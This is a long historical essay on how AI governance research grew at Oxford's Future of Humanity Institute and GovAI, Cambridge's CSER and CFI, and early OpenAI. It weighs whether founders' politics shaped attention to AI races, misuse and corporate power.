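Bostrom began raising money for AI policy research before any of the governance groups existed. In July 2015 his Oxford institute and the Cambridge centre won a joint grant of £1 million from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit focused on large-scale technological risks. The money came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). The grant paid for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which Bostrom led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of the Cambridge centre.

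At Oxford, one of the field's founders proposed governance research himself the year before Dafoe, the political scientist who later led the work, contacted him.

### Bostrom's policy centre

According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), Bostrom planned to develop policies that governments, industry leaders and others could enact before anyone built an AI more capable than people. He noted that policy on earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after they were in use. He expected danger both from the technology itself and from "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments.

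Companies appear in this summary only as partners who will help carry out the policies. We would expect this from a libertarian founder if the political explanation is right. But the summary is only a few paragraphs long and gives a single example, and the applicants were seeking money that Musk had donated, so they had an obvious reason not to choose companies as their example.

By September 2016 the centre had held a workshop on controlling AI systems and another on international governance and surveillance. Its own researchers worked on both technical and political questions. Armstrong co-wrote a paper on systems that people can safely interrupt. The philosopher Toby Ord drafted a comparison between AI and the development of the atomic bomb, and argued in an early paper that rational competitors might have strong incentives to avoid a dangerous race.

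Kumar also lists among the centre's continuing projects the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale, which Dafoe was setting up with Carrick Flynn, a lawyer. Although the group was at a different university, Bostrom's centre counted it as part of its own work from the start. Bostrom and Dafoe were already writing a paper together.

Dafoe joined Bostrom's institute in 2017 to establish the Governance of AI Program. Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, names Bostrom and Dafoe as its co-directors and describes it as the main research programme to come out of the 2015 centre. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that the institute added governance because of a growing conviction that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, since getting people to develop and use AI safely was a separate set of problems. Sandberg worked at the institute for most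 of its life and warns that his history is not unbiased. He had also belonged to the Extropians with Bostrom (Asterisk, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). He was writing with hindsight, but the 2015 grant confirms that the institute was interested in policy before Dafoe arrived.

### How people arrived

In a podcast interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said that as an undergraduate he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and prominent transhumanist. A graph in the book projected the growth of computing power and compared it with the brains of a dragonfly, a human and all humans together. Dafoe thought the comparison had serious problems, but it convinced him that very powerful computers would probably arrive within a century. He found Kurzweil's account of how society would then develop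 too optimistic and utopian.

He therefore came to AI through the same kind of book as many transhumanists, but disagreed with it about politics. This was before he had any graduate training, which is slight evidence that training alone doesn't explain his interests. However, he was recalling this about fifteen years later.

Dafoe began a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, hoping to study AI and humanity. The department emphasised how people's choices shape technology, but Dafoe wanted to know why people so often seem unable to choose. His master's thesis examined Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers tried to preserve their society by isolating it, until an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived. He concluded that military and economic competition limits the kind of society a group can build for itself. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he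 agreed with the old saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe then moved to political science, where he studied war and peace between great powers, and took a post at Yale. He still talked about AI with friends, and often reassured them that there was plenty of time because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that could. Dafoe had intended to work on AI once he had tenure, but he decided he could not wait and wrote to Bostrom.

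Dafoe moved in 2016 because of AlphaGo, and his earlier studies shaped what he worked on then. Neither the move nor the choice of work required him or Bostrom to change their politics.

Ben Garfinkel, who now leads GovAI, came to the field by a different route. He had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale and was considering a career in the philosophy of physics, but he doubted that it was very useful. He had become interested in effective altruism, and Dafoe was looking for researchers. Garfinkel spent about a year as a research assistant while also working for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He told this story in a conversation with his colleague Markus Anderljung (Anderljung and Garfinkel, *Fireside Chat*). He later started a doctorate in international relations because he thought he should have a degree closer to governance than physics.

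Anderljung had studied the history and philosophy of science and joined effective altruist groups at university in about 2011. He spent a few years as a management consultant, ran Effective Altruism Sweden, and then applied to several organisations, including GovAI, that might need someone to recruit staff and manage research. He did not think at the time that AI governance was the most important cause, and described it as "just part of a broader class of areas that seemed useful".

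Flynn came from public-interest work. He had a law degree from Yale and had worked for organisations in countries including Kenya, Liberia, Timor-Leste and India, according to *Carrick Flynn*, a profile by CSET, the Georgetown centre where he later worked. Bostrom remembers him arriving in Oxford and volunteering for the lowest-level office tasks. Flynn became the Oxford centre's founding assistant director. He is one of the few early staff whose party politics are public, because he ran unsuccessfully in a 2022 Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon.

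Jade Leung, who helped found and lead the centre, had trained as an engineer in New Zealand and studied environmental policy at Cambridge. Rhodes House's *Jade Leung* records that when she won her scholarship to Oxford in 2016, she planned to study water, energy and transport systems and was a trustee of a youth movement against poverty. She ended up studying how private firms take part in governing AI.

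Of these five, only Dafoe was a political scientist when he started. Flynn's and Leung's earlier work suggests they were not Extropian libertarians, though people of many political views join campaigns against poverty. Neither politics nor training explains very well why Garfinkel and Anderljung came. They came because effective altruism had persuaded them that the long-term future mattered and that AI might affect it, a belief Bostrom's book had done much to spread.

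### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe finished a first draft of the group's research agenda in July 2017 and published the full version, *AI Governance*, in August 2018 (Dafoe 2018). The agenda addresses readers who prioritize extreme risks and names effective altruists among them.

Dafoe divides the subject into three clusters of research and compares them to parts of planning a new city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI will be able to do, when, and how hard it will be to make safe, much as city planners have to know the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers the conflicts between companies, governments and the public, which are like those between a city's developers, residents and businesses. "Ideal governance", which Dafoe describes as the least developed cluster, is like finding a design for the city that people could agree on.

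The clusters depend on one another. A political scientist, for example, has to know something about the engineering problem before recommending a treaty, because the cost of safety affects whether companies will adopt it voluntarily. Dafoe describes a range of opinions about how much preventing a catastrophe would add to the cost of developing a system. If it adds only 1–10%, companies will probably pay for it. If it adds 10–100%, the result depends on their incentives, whether they learn from early accidents, and how close their competitors are. If it more than doubles the cost, competing companies are unlikely to remain cautious voluntarily, and the world may need new institutions.

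Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophe:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, persuasion, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could move power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders.
- **Great-power war.** A state might attack first because AI has given it a temporary advantage or threatens to give one to its rival, or a crisis might escalate faster than people can manage.
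- **Misalignment.** Superhuman systems that do not share human values could cause extinction, and a race makes this more likely because safety work takes time.
- **Value erosion through competition.** Each competitor repeatedly has to choose between what it cares about and what will keep it in the contest. A democracy might give up privacy, for example, because a rival state gains so much from surveillance.

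Of these dangers, only misalignment requires AI systems to disobey. The totalitarian leader, the general and the competitor can all have machines that work exactly as they wish. Dafoe's concern about power and races is therefore mostly independent of misalignment, although he also makes the familiar argument that races matter because they reduce safety. Value erosion closely resembles his thesis about Japan, in which competition forces people to accept changes they would otherwise have refused.

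His account of surveillance begins with the data that people already produce through searches, emails, phones and cameras. AI could infer each person's intentions and friendships from these data, which would give power to whoever held the information, most likely a government. Dictators have needed soldiers who were willing to fire on the public, and some fell when their soldiers refused. Autonomous weapons would remove this protection, because a dictator could use them without anyone's consent.

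Dafoe also wanted to use surveillance for good purposes, such as checking that a rival country was keeping an agreement about AI or stopping someone from building a weapon that might destroy the world. He hoped encryption would let investigators search data for particular signs of danger without reading the rest. His options for international control ranged from an agency that sets safety standards to an authority with a monopoly on the dangerous technology, and he accepted that safety "may require concentration of power and authority". He asked how to protect such an authority from takeover and suggested starting from the usual safeguards, such as elections, independent courts and the division of power. The singleton Bostrom described in 2005 posed the same problem, but Dafoe connected it to a large literature on constitutions and proposed recruiting people who know that literature.

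Dafoe gives private companies less attention than states, but much more than Bostrom or Shulman had. AI services tend towards oligopoly, in which a few firms dominate a market, because a service with more customers collects more data, improves faster and so attracts still more customers. Such a service is also expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer. Dafoe gives Google, Facebook and Amazon as examples, and he told Wiblin and Harris that even the AI of 2017 could produce a global oligopoly if people just kept applying it.

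He expects oligopoly to do mostly economic harm. Owners of capital would take a larger share of income, countries without AI companies would fall behind, and governments would abandon free trade to build up national champions. He mentions corporations once among the groups that might gain power over the public, but the tyrant in his list of catastrophes is a political leader. He also thought questions about the international economy would matter most until AI brought a strategic military advantage, after which security would probably dominate.

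Dafoe did not think markets would solve the problem of oligopoly, yet he nearly left out the possibility of a company escaping everyone's control. His training explains this more simply than libertarian politics would, since scholars of war and peace mostly study states. The founders' politics could still have influenced him indirectly, because he was writing at Bostrom's institute and took comments from many of Bostrom's colleagues.

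### Whom Dafoe thanked

Dafoe thanks 39 people, 13 of them "especially". The following table sorts them roughly by career. The borderline cases are people who started working on long-term AI risk around the beginning of 2016, such as Dario Amodei, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

| | All 39 | The 13 thanked "especially" |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 14 | 6 |
| Borderline | 5 | 3 |
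| Established outside scholars and officials | 4 | 0 |
| Other newcomers | 16 | 4 |

The insiders include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Shulman and the funder Tallinn. The established outsiders are the political scientists Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager, and Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy. Most of the other newcomers were young researchers, several of them on Dafoe's staff.

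Insiders make up 36% of the list, or 49% if all the borderline cases count as insiders, so the result depends heavily on a few starting dates. The more serious problem is that an acknowledgement is very weak evidence of influence. Authors thank people out of courtesy, and someone Dafoe thanks may have read ten pages or argued with him for a year. The table still shows that he consulted the old circle widely, and that no senior scholar from outside it was among those who helped him most.

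Dafoe's specific credits are better evidence of influence. He thanks Shulman for a passage on how AI translation, news filters and lie detectors might change domestic politics. He thanks Daniel Dewey, whom Bostrom's institute had hired in 2012 for technical safety research, for a clear statement of the risks in his list of catastrophes. He refers readers to *Superintelligence* for an overview of the field, including the chapters on decisive strategic advantage and on a world with many AI powers. Some of the agenda's political content thus came from people who had worked on AI risk for years.

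### Early papers and the windfall clause

The group's first reports were mostly about states and people who might use AI to do harm. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (March 2018) analysed China's national AI strategy. Leung told Creighton that this research was meant to establish what China wanted from AI and what Chinese thinkers believed about safety and cooperation. This mattered to a group that feared a race, because governments can start one by misjudging each other. Dafoe made this point about Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Newspapers treated the remark as Russian strategy, though Putin had made it while talking to students about their science projects.

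*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2018, looked at how criminals, governments and others could use AI to attack computers, people and political life. According to GovAI's page *Ben Garfinkel*, the contributors came from Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centre, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security, among others. Misuse is a clear case of independent concern, because the machine does what the attacker wants. The lead author, Miles Brundage, had joined Bostrom's 2015 centre early on.

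In 2019 Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, argued that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse left out a third kind, which they called structural risk. This is the risk that AI will change the political or economic situation so that well-meaning and competent leaders feel pressure to make dangerous decisions. For instance, if a new sensor lets one state find its rival's missile submarines, the rival may decide it has to fire its missiles early in a crisis or lose them, even though the sensor worked properly and nobody misused it.

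The windfall clause dealt with companies more directly. Cullen O'Keefe, Flynn, Garfinkel, Leung, Dafoe and a colleague, Peter Cihon, developed Bostrom's suggestion from *Superintelligence* into a detailed proposal. Under the clause, a company promises to give up a substantial part of its profits if it captures an extremely large part of the world economy. Companies have to make the promise early, while each is unlikely ever to earn that much.

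Suppose that the world produces $100 trillion a year and a company agrees to give away half of any annual profit above $1 trillion, or 1% of world output. If it earns $900 billion, it pays nothing. If it earns $3 trillion, it pays $1 trillion, half of the $2 trillion above the threshold. If its directors think there is a one in a thousand chance of earning $3 trillion in some future year, and otherwise expect to stay below the threshold, the promise has an expected cost of only $1 billion for that year.

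The clause would reduce inequality, and it might also make a race less dangerous by giving the losers a share in the winner's success. But like Bostrom's suggestion, it would leave the company in control of its AI, even though most of the team that worked on the idea were newcomers. The directors in the example would still have $2 trillion and the most powerful technology in the world, and nobody outside the company would have gained a vote.

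### Bostrom between 2016 and 2018

In April 2016 Bostrom finished a paper on whether AI developers should share their research openly. He argued that openness may make it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, but can also narrow the gap between competitors and so encourage them to take risks. Both political dangers had appeared in his earlier work, the first in his 2005 singleton paper and the second in the 2013 model.

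The paper Bostrom wrote with Dafoe and Flynn proposes standards for judging any policy on superintelligent AI. Some concern safety and speed. Others, such as universal benefit, magnanimity and continuity, concern how people who do not control the technology will fare. In his agenda, Dafoe adopts the paper's argument for early promises to share wealth. The same argument underlies the windfall clause.

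In 2018 Bostrom circulated *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as a working paper. He hypothesised that at some level of technological development civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", roughly today's world of separate states with a limited ability to prevent harm. He argued that a reliable escape would require much stronger policing and global governance. This proposal is very far from libertarianism, and it follows quite naturally from the singleton paper of thirteen years before.

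Bostrom's opinions on these subjects therefore changed little, but his use of the institute's resources changed a lot. In 2011 and 2012 it hired Armstrong and Dewey, its first researchers specifically for AI, to work on technical safety. After 2015 he raised money for policy, took on Brundage, wrote with Dafoe and co-directed a governance programme with him. This counts as updating, even though he had long believed the subject mattered.

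Lack of money is a plausible reason for the delay. Until 2016 the institute got about 60% of its funds from the Oxford Martin School and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company for which it studied risk models. Sandberg recalls that in the early years the institute's researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Funding rose sharply after *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. An institute that can afford only two AI researchers has to choose its topics more strictly than one with forty staff. But lack of money does not explain why Bostrom chose technical safety first.

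Published papers also leave out some of the changes in people's thinking. Garfinkel said in *Fireside Chat* that many people's reasons for working on AI governance had changed since *Superintelligence*. The book concentrates on a leap to advanced AI within days or weeks and on the danger of losing control of it. Many people stopped expecting such a leap. Others, including Garfinkel, began to worry about risks that the book mentions but doesn't focus on. For example, if machines do most work and most of the tasks of government, leaders may no longer need the public, and democracy could weaken without any accident. Garfinkel thought the written record was at its worst in November 2018, when people had changed their justifications "quite a bit" but had published little about it beyond a few blog posts.

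This makes it hard to say who changed whose mind. If an insider revised his views in conversation in 2017, there would be no record of it, and a newcomer who published the same views in 2018 would look like their source. A history based on published papers will therefore tend to give newcomers too much credit.

### Leaving Oxford

The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and grew into the largest team in Bostrom's institute. GovAI reported that in 2019 it had seven core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators, and that more than 250 people applied for five fellowship places. It left the university in 2021. Sandberg attributes the departure to the restrictions of Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The immediate cause was that Dafoe had accepted a senior post at DeepMind and the university would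 not let him hold both jobs.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he had already been advising DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg informally, and that he could do more from inside the company. He believes that a few people make a great difference at decisive moments in history, so it is worth advising those who are likely to be among them and supporting the ones with good judgement. He considers Hassabis and Legg such people. He may be right about them, but this approach relies on the character of the people who control the technology, much as Yudkowsky had relied on the ethics of programmers in 2004. A student of power concentration would first ask who could stop them if their character failed.

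GovAI now says its central focus is the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. It says it also supports work on a wider set of problems, including inequality, privacy and unaccountable decisions by companies. Security can cover both misuse and misalignment, so the change is not a return to the founders' agenda. But after ten years, the companies' own power is still a secondary subject at the group that did most to establish the field.

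### The five predictions at Oxford

In his 2015 proposal, Bostrom planned research on irresponsible governments and on policy in general, which adds a little to the evidence that the founders did not neglect power and AI races. But he also expected companies to help, which slightly strengthens the evidence that they overlooked private power.

The prediction that newcomers with different politics would bring about the change is half right. Newcomers wrote the agenda and most of the reports that followed. What is known about Flynn and Leung suggests that their politics differed from the Extropians', and Dafoe had rejected Kurzweil's optimism as a student. But none of the newcomers who have described their arrival mentions a political disagreement with the founders. Dafoe describes an intellectual interest that became urgent in 2016, and Garfinkel and Anderljung cite effective altruism, which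 they shared with many of the insiders. Training explains what is in Dafoe's agenda better than politics does, but it doesn't explain why a physicist and a philosopher of science joined him.

According to the explanation, insiders should not have changed, but at Oxford they did. Bostrom moved money and staff into governance research before Dafoe arrived, and Shulman and Dewey contributed to the agenda. This counts against the claim that politics *determined* what the founders could study. A defender could answer that Bostrom had never neglected the subject and so had nothing to change. That would save the prediction, but the defender would have to give up the claim about early neglect, at least for Bostrom.

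Oxford is not a proper test of what a group would do if its founders had different politics and owed nothing to the old circle, because Bostrom co-directed the programme there. His centre had helped set up even the group at Yale.

The explanation's least accurate prediction is that governance research would struggle wherever the founders controlled hiring and money. It grew faster than any other subject in Bostrom's institute, and administrators in the philosophy faculty were the ones who held it back. Bostrom did not control everything, since Open Philanthropy supplied most of the later money and team leaders had wide freedom, but he could have refused to co-direct the programme or to write with Dafoe. His presence also does not seem to have steered researchers away from the power of companies, since Leung chose private firms as her main subject while working in his institute and became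 head of research for its governance team.

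## Cambridge: founders from outside the libertarian circle

Martin Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, who founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, did not come from the Extropian circle of the 1990s. Rees was Britain's Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and sits in the House of Lords as an independent crossbencher. Price was the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. Tallinn is a programmer who had become rich by co-founding Skype. According to the political-composition explanation, such a group should have differed from Bostrom and Yudkowsky from the start by ranking the risk from powerful owners of AI above the risk from machines that disobey.

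### Extinction first

The Cambridge founders started with much the same ranking as Bostrom. When the University of Cambridge announced the proposed centre, it described the subject as technologies that might pose "extinction-level" risks. The list included biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, but most of the announcement was about AI. It began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Price compared humans after such an explosion to gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment, not because people are hostile to them. Nobody owns the machine in this comparison, and the announcement does not mention races between companies or states.

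A centre with existential risk in its name was bound to put extinction first, and a press release does not set out a full research programme. But a permanent dictatorship would also fit Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, so founders who distrusted the owners of technology could easily have added it to the list.

Tallinn complicates the test because he already belonged to the older circle. He had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, given money to Yudkowsky's institute and invested in DeepMind. Price became interested in AI after a chance meeting with Tallinn, who told him that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price then introduced Tallinn to Rees. The worry about misalignment therefore reached Cambridge from Yudkowsky through Tallinn, so we can learn little from the centre's first priorities about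 what people with no link to the older circle would have chosen.

Price could take up Yudkowsky's problem without sharing his politics. He was impressed that someone "with his feet so firmly on the ground in the industry" took it seriously. The idea passed easily between people with different backgrounds, which suggests that a field can inherit its founders' priorities without their ideology.

Rees is a better test than Price because he published *Our Final Century* in 2003, long before he met Tallinn. The American edition's subtitle mentions terror, error and environmental disaster, so Rees was already worried about people misusing technology. But he was thinking mainly of small groups with dangerous weapons, and his background outside libertarian circles did not lead him to the separate problem of a company that nobody can overrule.

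The centre's researchers later wrote about the power of technology companies and of rich donors, even though Tallinn's money could also have kept the centre close to the old agenda and Elon Musk sat on its advisory board. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* records that by June 2022 the centre had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. This is not much for a university centre over several years, but it leaves out his other gifts.

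### A second centre

Price was also the first academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in October 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many fields. CFI's executive director was Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat. In his 2012 book *Immortality*, Cave argues that the hope of living forever is a mistake, so he is unlikely to be a transhumanist.

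CFI's mission is to help people make the best of AI's opportunities over the coming decades. Its projects have ranged from the transparency of algorithms to the effects of AI on democracy. Misalignment was one subject among many, included through CFI's partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell studies it. Cave has treated the fear of superintelligence as something that needs a historical explanation. In 2020 Cave and his colleague Kanta Dihal argued that people imagine AI as white, and that this could worsen bias and direct concern to the wrong problems.

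CFI, led by a newcomer with no transhumanist sympathies, ranked the risks differently, as predicted, but the politics of its founders may not be the reason. Price helped to found both centres, and the second agenda was much broader than the first even though nothing suggests that his politics changed between 2012 and 2016. The money now came from a general research charity, and many of the staff came from the humanities. The public debate had also changed, since Google had bought DeepMind and *Superintelligence* had become a success in the meantime. Any of these changes could explain the broader agenda.

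### Three dangers of a race

The executive directors of the two centres, Cave and CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote a paper together in 2017. Ó hÉigeartaigh was an insider who had led the 2015 policy centre with Bostrom, while Cave was a newcomer. According to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018), the paper won a prize at a new conference on AI, ethics and society, sponsored by the Partnership on AI, an organisation of leading AI firms.

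*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) starts from the growing habit of describing AI as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that this partly reflects real events, since companies were competing for a small number of skilled researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They distinguish the dangers of talking about a race, of having one, and of somebody winning it.

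Talk of a race suggests that only one side can win, which makes cooperation look like weakness and makes it harder to discuss how everyone might benefit. An actual race gives competitors a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and can lead to conflict between states. Victory would give one group overwhelming power, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that we would distrust more of the possible winners than we would trust.

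The worry about cutting corners is mostly instrumental, while the worries about conflict and victory are independent. The 2013 model left out victory. Cave may have added it, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, the insider, evidently shared the concern. His slides for a solo talk on AI races (Ó hÉigeartaigh 2019) listed concentration of power and included the question "What if race is won?"

The paper's most original claim is that the talk is itself harmful. An invented example shows when this can be true. Two governments each decide whether to race or hold back. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let r be the probability, in one government's opinion, that its rival will race. Then

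- holding back is worth 3(1 − r) on average;
- racing is worth 2(1 − r) + r.

Holding back is better as long as r is below 50%. If speeches and newspaper articles predicting a race raise r from 30% to 60% in both capitals, they cause both governments to race. Each then scores 1 instead of the 3 it would have scored had both held back.

This result depends on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 4 instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of r, and the speeches would make no difference. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore strong if governments see AI as like electricity, which many countries can profit from at once, but weak if they expect the winner to dominate everyone else. Ó hÉigeartaigh recognises this in his slides, where he asks whether an unassailable lead is achievable and adds that "beliefs matter".

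His ideal was a global cooperative project whose benefits everyone could expect to share. The slides do not explain who would restrain this single project, which is also the difficulty with the mergers recommended in the 2013 model.

### Who gains from the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with a much sharper accusation. In a passage quoted by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he writes that the story of a race between China and America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His related article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

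Some of the evidence appears in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article by one of his co-authors. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power for a single large project. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that does want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

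The article also describes how companies have used the story. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a Californian bill on safety testing, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

The evidence about companies is stronger than the evidence about China. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop it. A Chinese company close behind the leaders would also put pressure on them whatever its government intended, as a close rival does in the 2013 model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even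 if it is not racing now. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described this danger in 2018.

The main change between the two papers is that the later one pays more attention to who benefits from the race story. The 2018 paper treated the story as a mistake that researchers could help correct, while the 2025 paper also treated it as a way for companies to obtain contracts and avoid regulation. This is a clear case of an insider becoming more worried about private power. His politics did not have to change for this, because the companies had lobbied publicly in the intervening years.

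He was also criticising part of his own field. Transformer lists Georgetown's CSET and the research organisation RAND, both of which Open Philanthropy funded, among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's attempt to keep China behind. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder.

Other Cambridge researchers had begun to study companies before 2025. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, who worked at CSER, used a method from research on trade unions to ask when employees can stop their employers from doing something harmful. AI specialists were scarce and hard to replace, so a company lost a lot if they left. In one small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few of these workers belonged to unions, and many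 had signed agreements that prevented them from speaking publicly.

Belfield also treated military AI as needing the consent of the government, the managers and the employees, so that any of the three can block it. This directly answers the question of who could overrule a company's directors, which Bostrom had mostly left open. But this check depends on a shortage of skilled people, and Belfield expected universities to train many more. Cambridge researchers also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

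### *Democratising Risk*

By 2021 some of the criticism at Cambridge concerned the field itself. Cremer and Kemp criticized both its methods and its founders' "techno-utopian approach". Their criticism of the methods offers a rival explanation for the neglect of power.

Researchers on existential risk usually take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everybody. Specialists in climate and disasters also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are, and whether the response might make things worse. For example, spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet might look safe when considered alone, but if a war stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly and could cause a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp argue that looking for direct ways to kill everyone favours speculative dangers such as misaligned AI, because nobody can yet rule them out. This method would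 also rank power concentration low, since a company that escapes control need not kill anyone. A socialist using it would probably rank the risks in the same order.

Cremer and Kemp also criticise technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop a useful technology from arriving. Their criticism covers a more careful version, in which military and economic competition forces technologies on everyone. That version is close to what Dafoe concluded from the history of Japan. People who believe in determinism will try to make AI safe before it arrives, and will see little point in asking whether a company should be allowed to build it. Cremer and Kemp cite a counterexample, the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research.

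A footnote by Cremer and Kemp offers a useful test of the founders' motives. They observe that researchers on existential risk are often willing to ban or delay dangerous work in biology, but not in AI. A general libertarian dislike of regulation would apply to both. Cremer and Kemp suggest that AI is central to the techno-utopian vision of the future, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. If they are right, the difference comes from transhumanism rather than libertarianism. The other possible explanation is that bans are easier to enforce in biology. Cremer and Kemp had not seen a convincing argument for this, but AI was already far more profitable than dangerous virus research, so more people would have resisted a ban on AI work.

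Cremer and Kemp worry about the power of governments at least as much as that of companies, because leaders often use emergencies to escape ordinary limits, and the threat of extinction would be the largest emergency. They point to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers constant surveillance of everyone as a protection against dangerous inventions. The states, armies and technology firms that would run this surveillance are also the main creators of the dangers. Cremer and Kemp would use surveys and citizens' assemblies to give ordinary people a say in which risks to take, and would recruit researchers with more varied values.

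The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. When Cremer and Kemp released it in December 2021, Cremer wrote on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend donors. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified.

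Several people connected with those donors replied in the discussion. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, offered to help fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. A grant-maker promised not to hold such a paper against anyone in his decisions, and another commenter wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

These promises are compatible with Cremer's account, because donors can narrow a field without punishing anyone if researchers expect punishment and keep quiet. This somewhat supports the claim that a young field preserves its founders' outlook through money and hiring. But the dispute was about moral theory, methods and the standing of the movement's leaders, and nothing in Cremer's account suggests that donors objected to research on companies or AI races.

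Other readers thought the paper had earned its hostile reception. One complained that it covered too much and often asserted its conclusions instead of arguing for them. The same reader found it implausible that no reviewer had explained why speeding up protective technologies might be easier than banning dangerous ones, and pointed out that the paper never asks how future generations could take part in democratic decisions. The last objection is strong, because future people cannot sit in a citizens' assembly, and their interests are the main reason longtermists give for studying extinction.

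Cremer also wanted to break up the large funding bodies and let the community control how they distribute money. Critiques of EA (2023), a podcast featuring interviews with both authors, links to a later reply whose title is the objection that the community does not own its donors' money.

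## OpenAI: technology founders who feared one company's control

OpenAI's founders were investors and engineers who were worried about Google in particular. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say that nobody could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind sixteen months earlier. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit.

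Most of what we know about their motives comes from emails disclosed in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. Each side chose what to release. The emails are good evidence of what people wrote to one another, but they leave out anything the founders settled in person.

### A rival to Google

In June 2015 Altman proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", a distributed version of the future that he thought was the safest. A foundation would own the technology, which would be used for the good of the world. When it was not obvious how to do that, the decision would fall to Altman and four billionaires, who were Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to the whole plan. It left the hard cases to these five people, whereas Yudkowsky had refused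 in 2004 to give programmers a larger vote than anyone else.

Musk and Altman drafted the public announcement that December. Musk wanted it to say that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated". About an hour later Altman sent back a version in which AI would "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The published version dropped the warning about concentration but kept the proposed remedy, which was to distribute AI widely. The text reproduced that day in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) describes AI as an extension of individual human wills, to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), lacks the word "safely", though MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted the word at the time.

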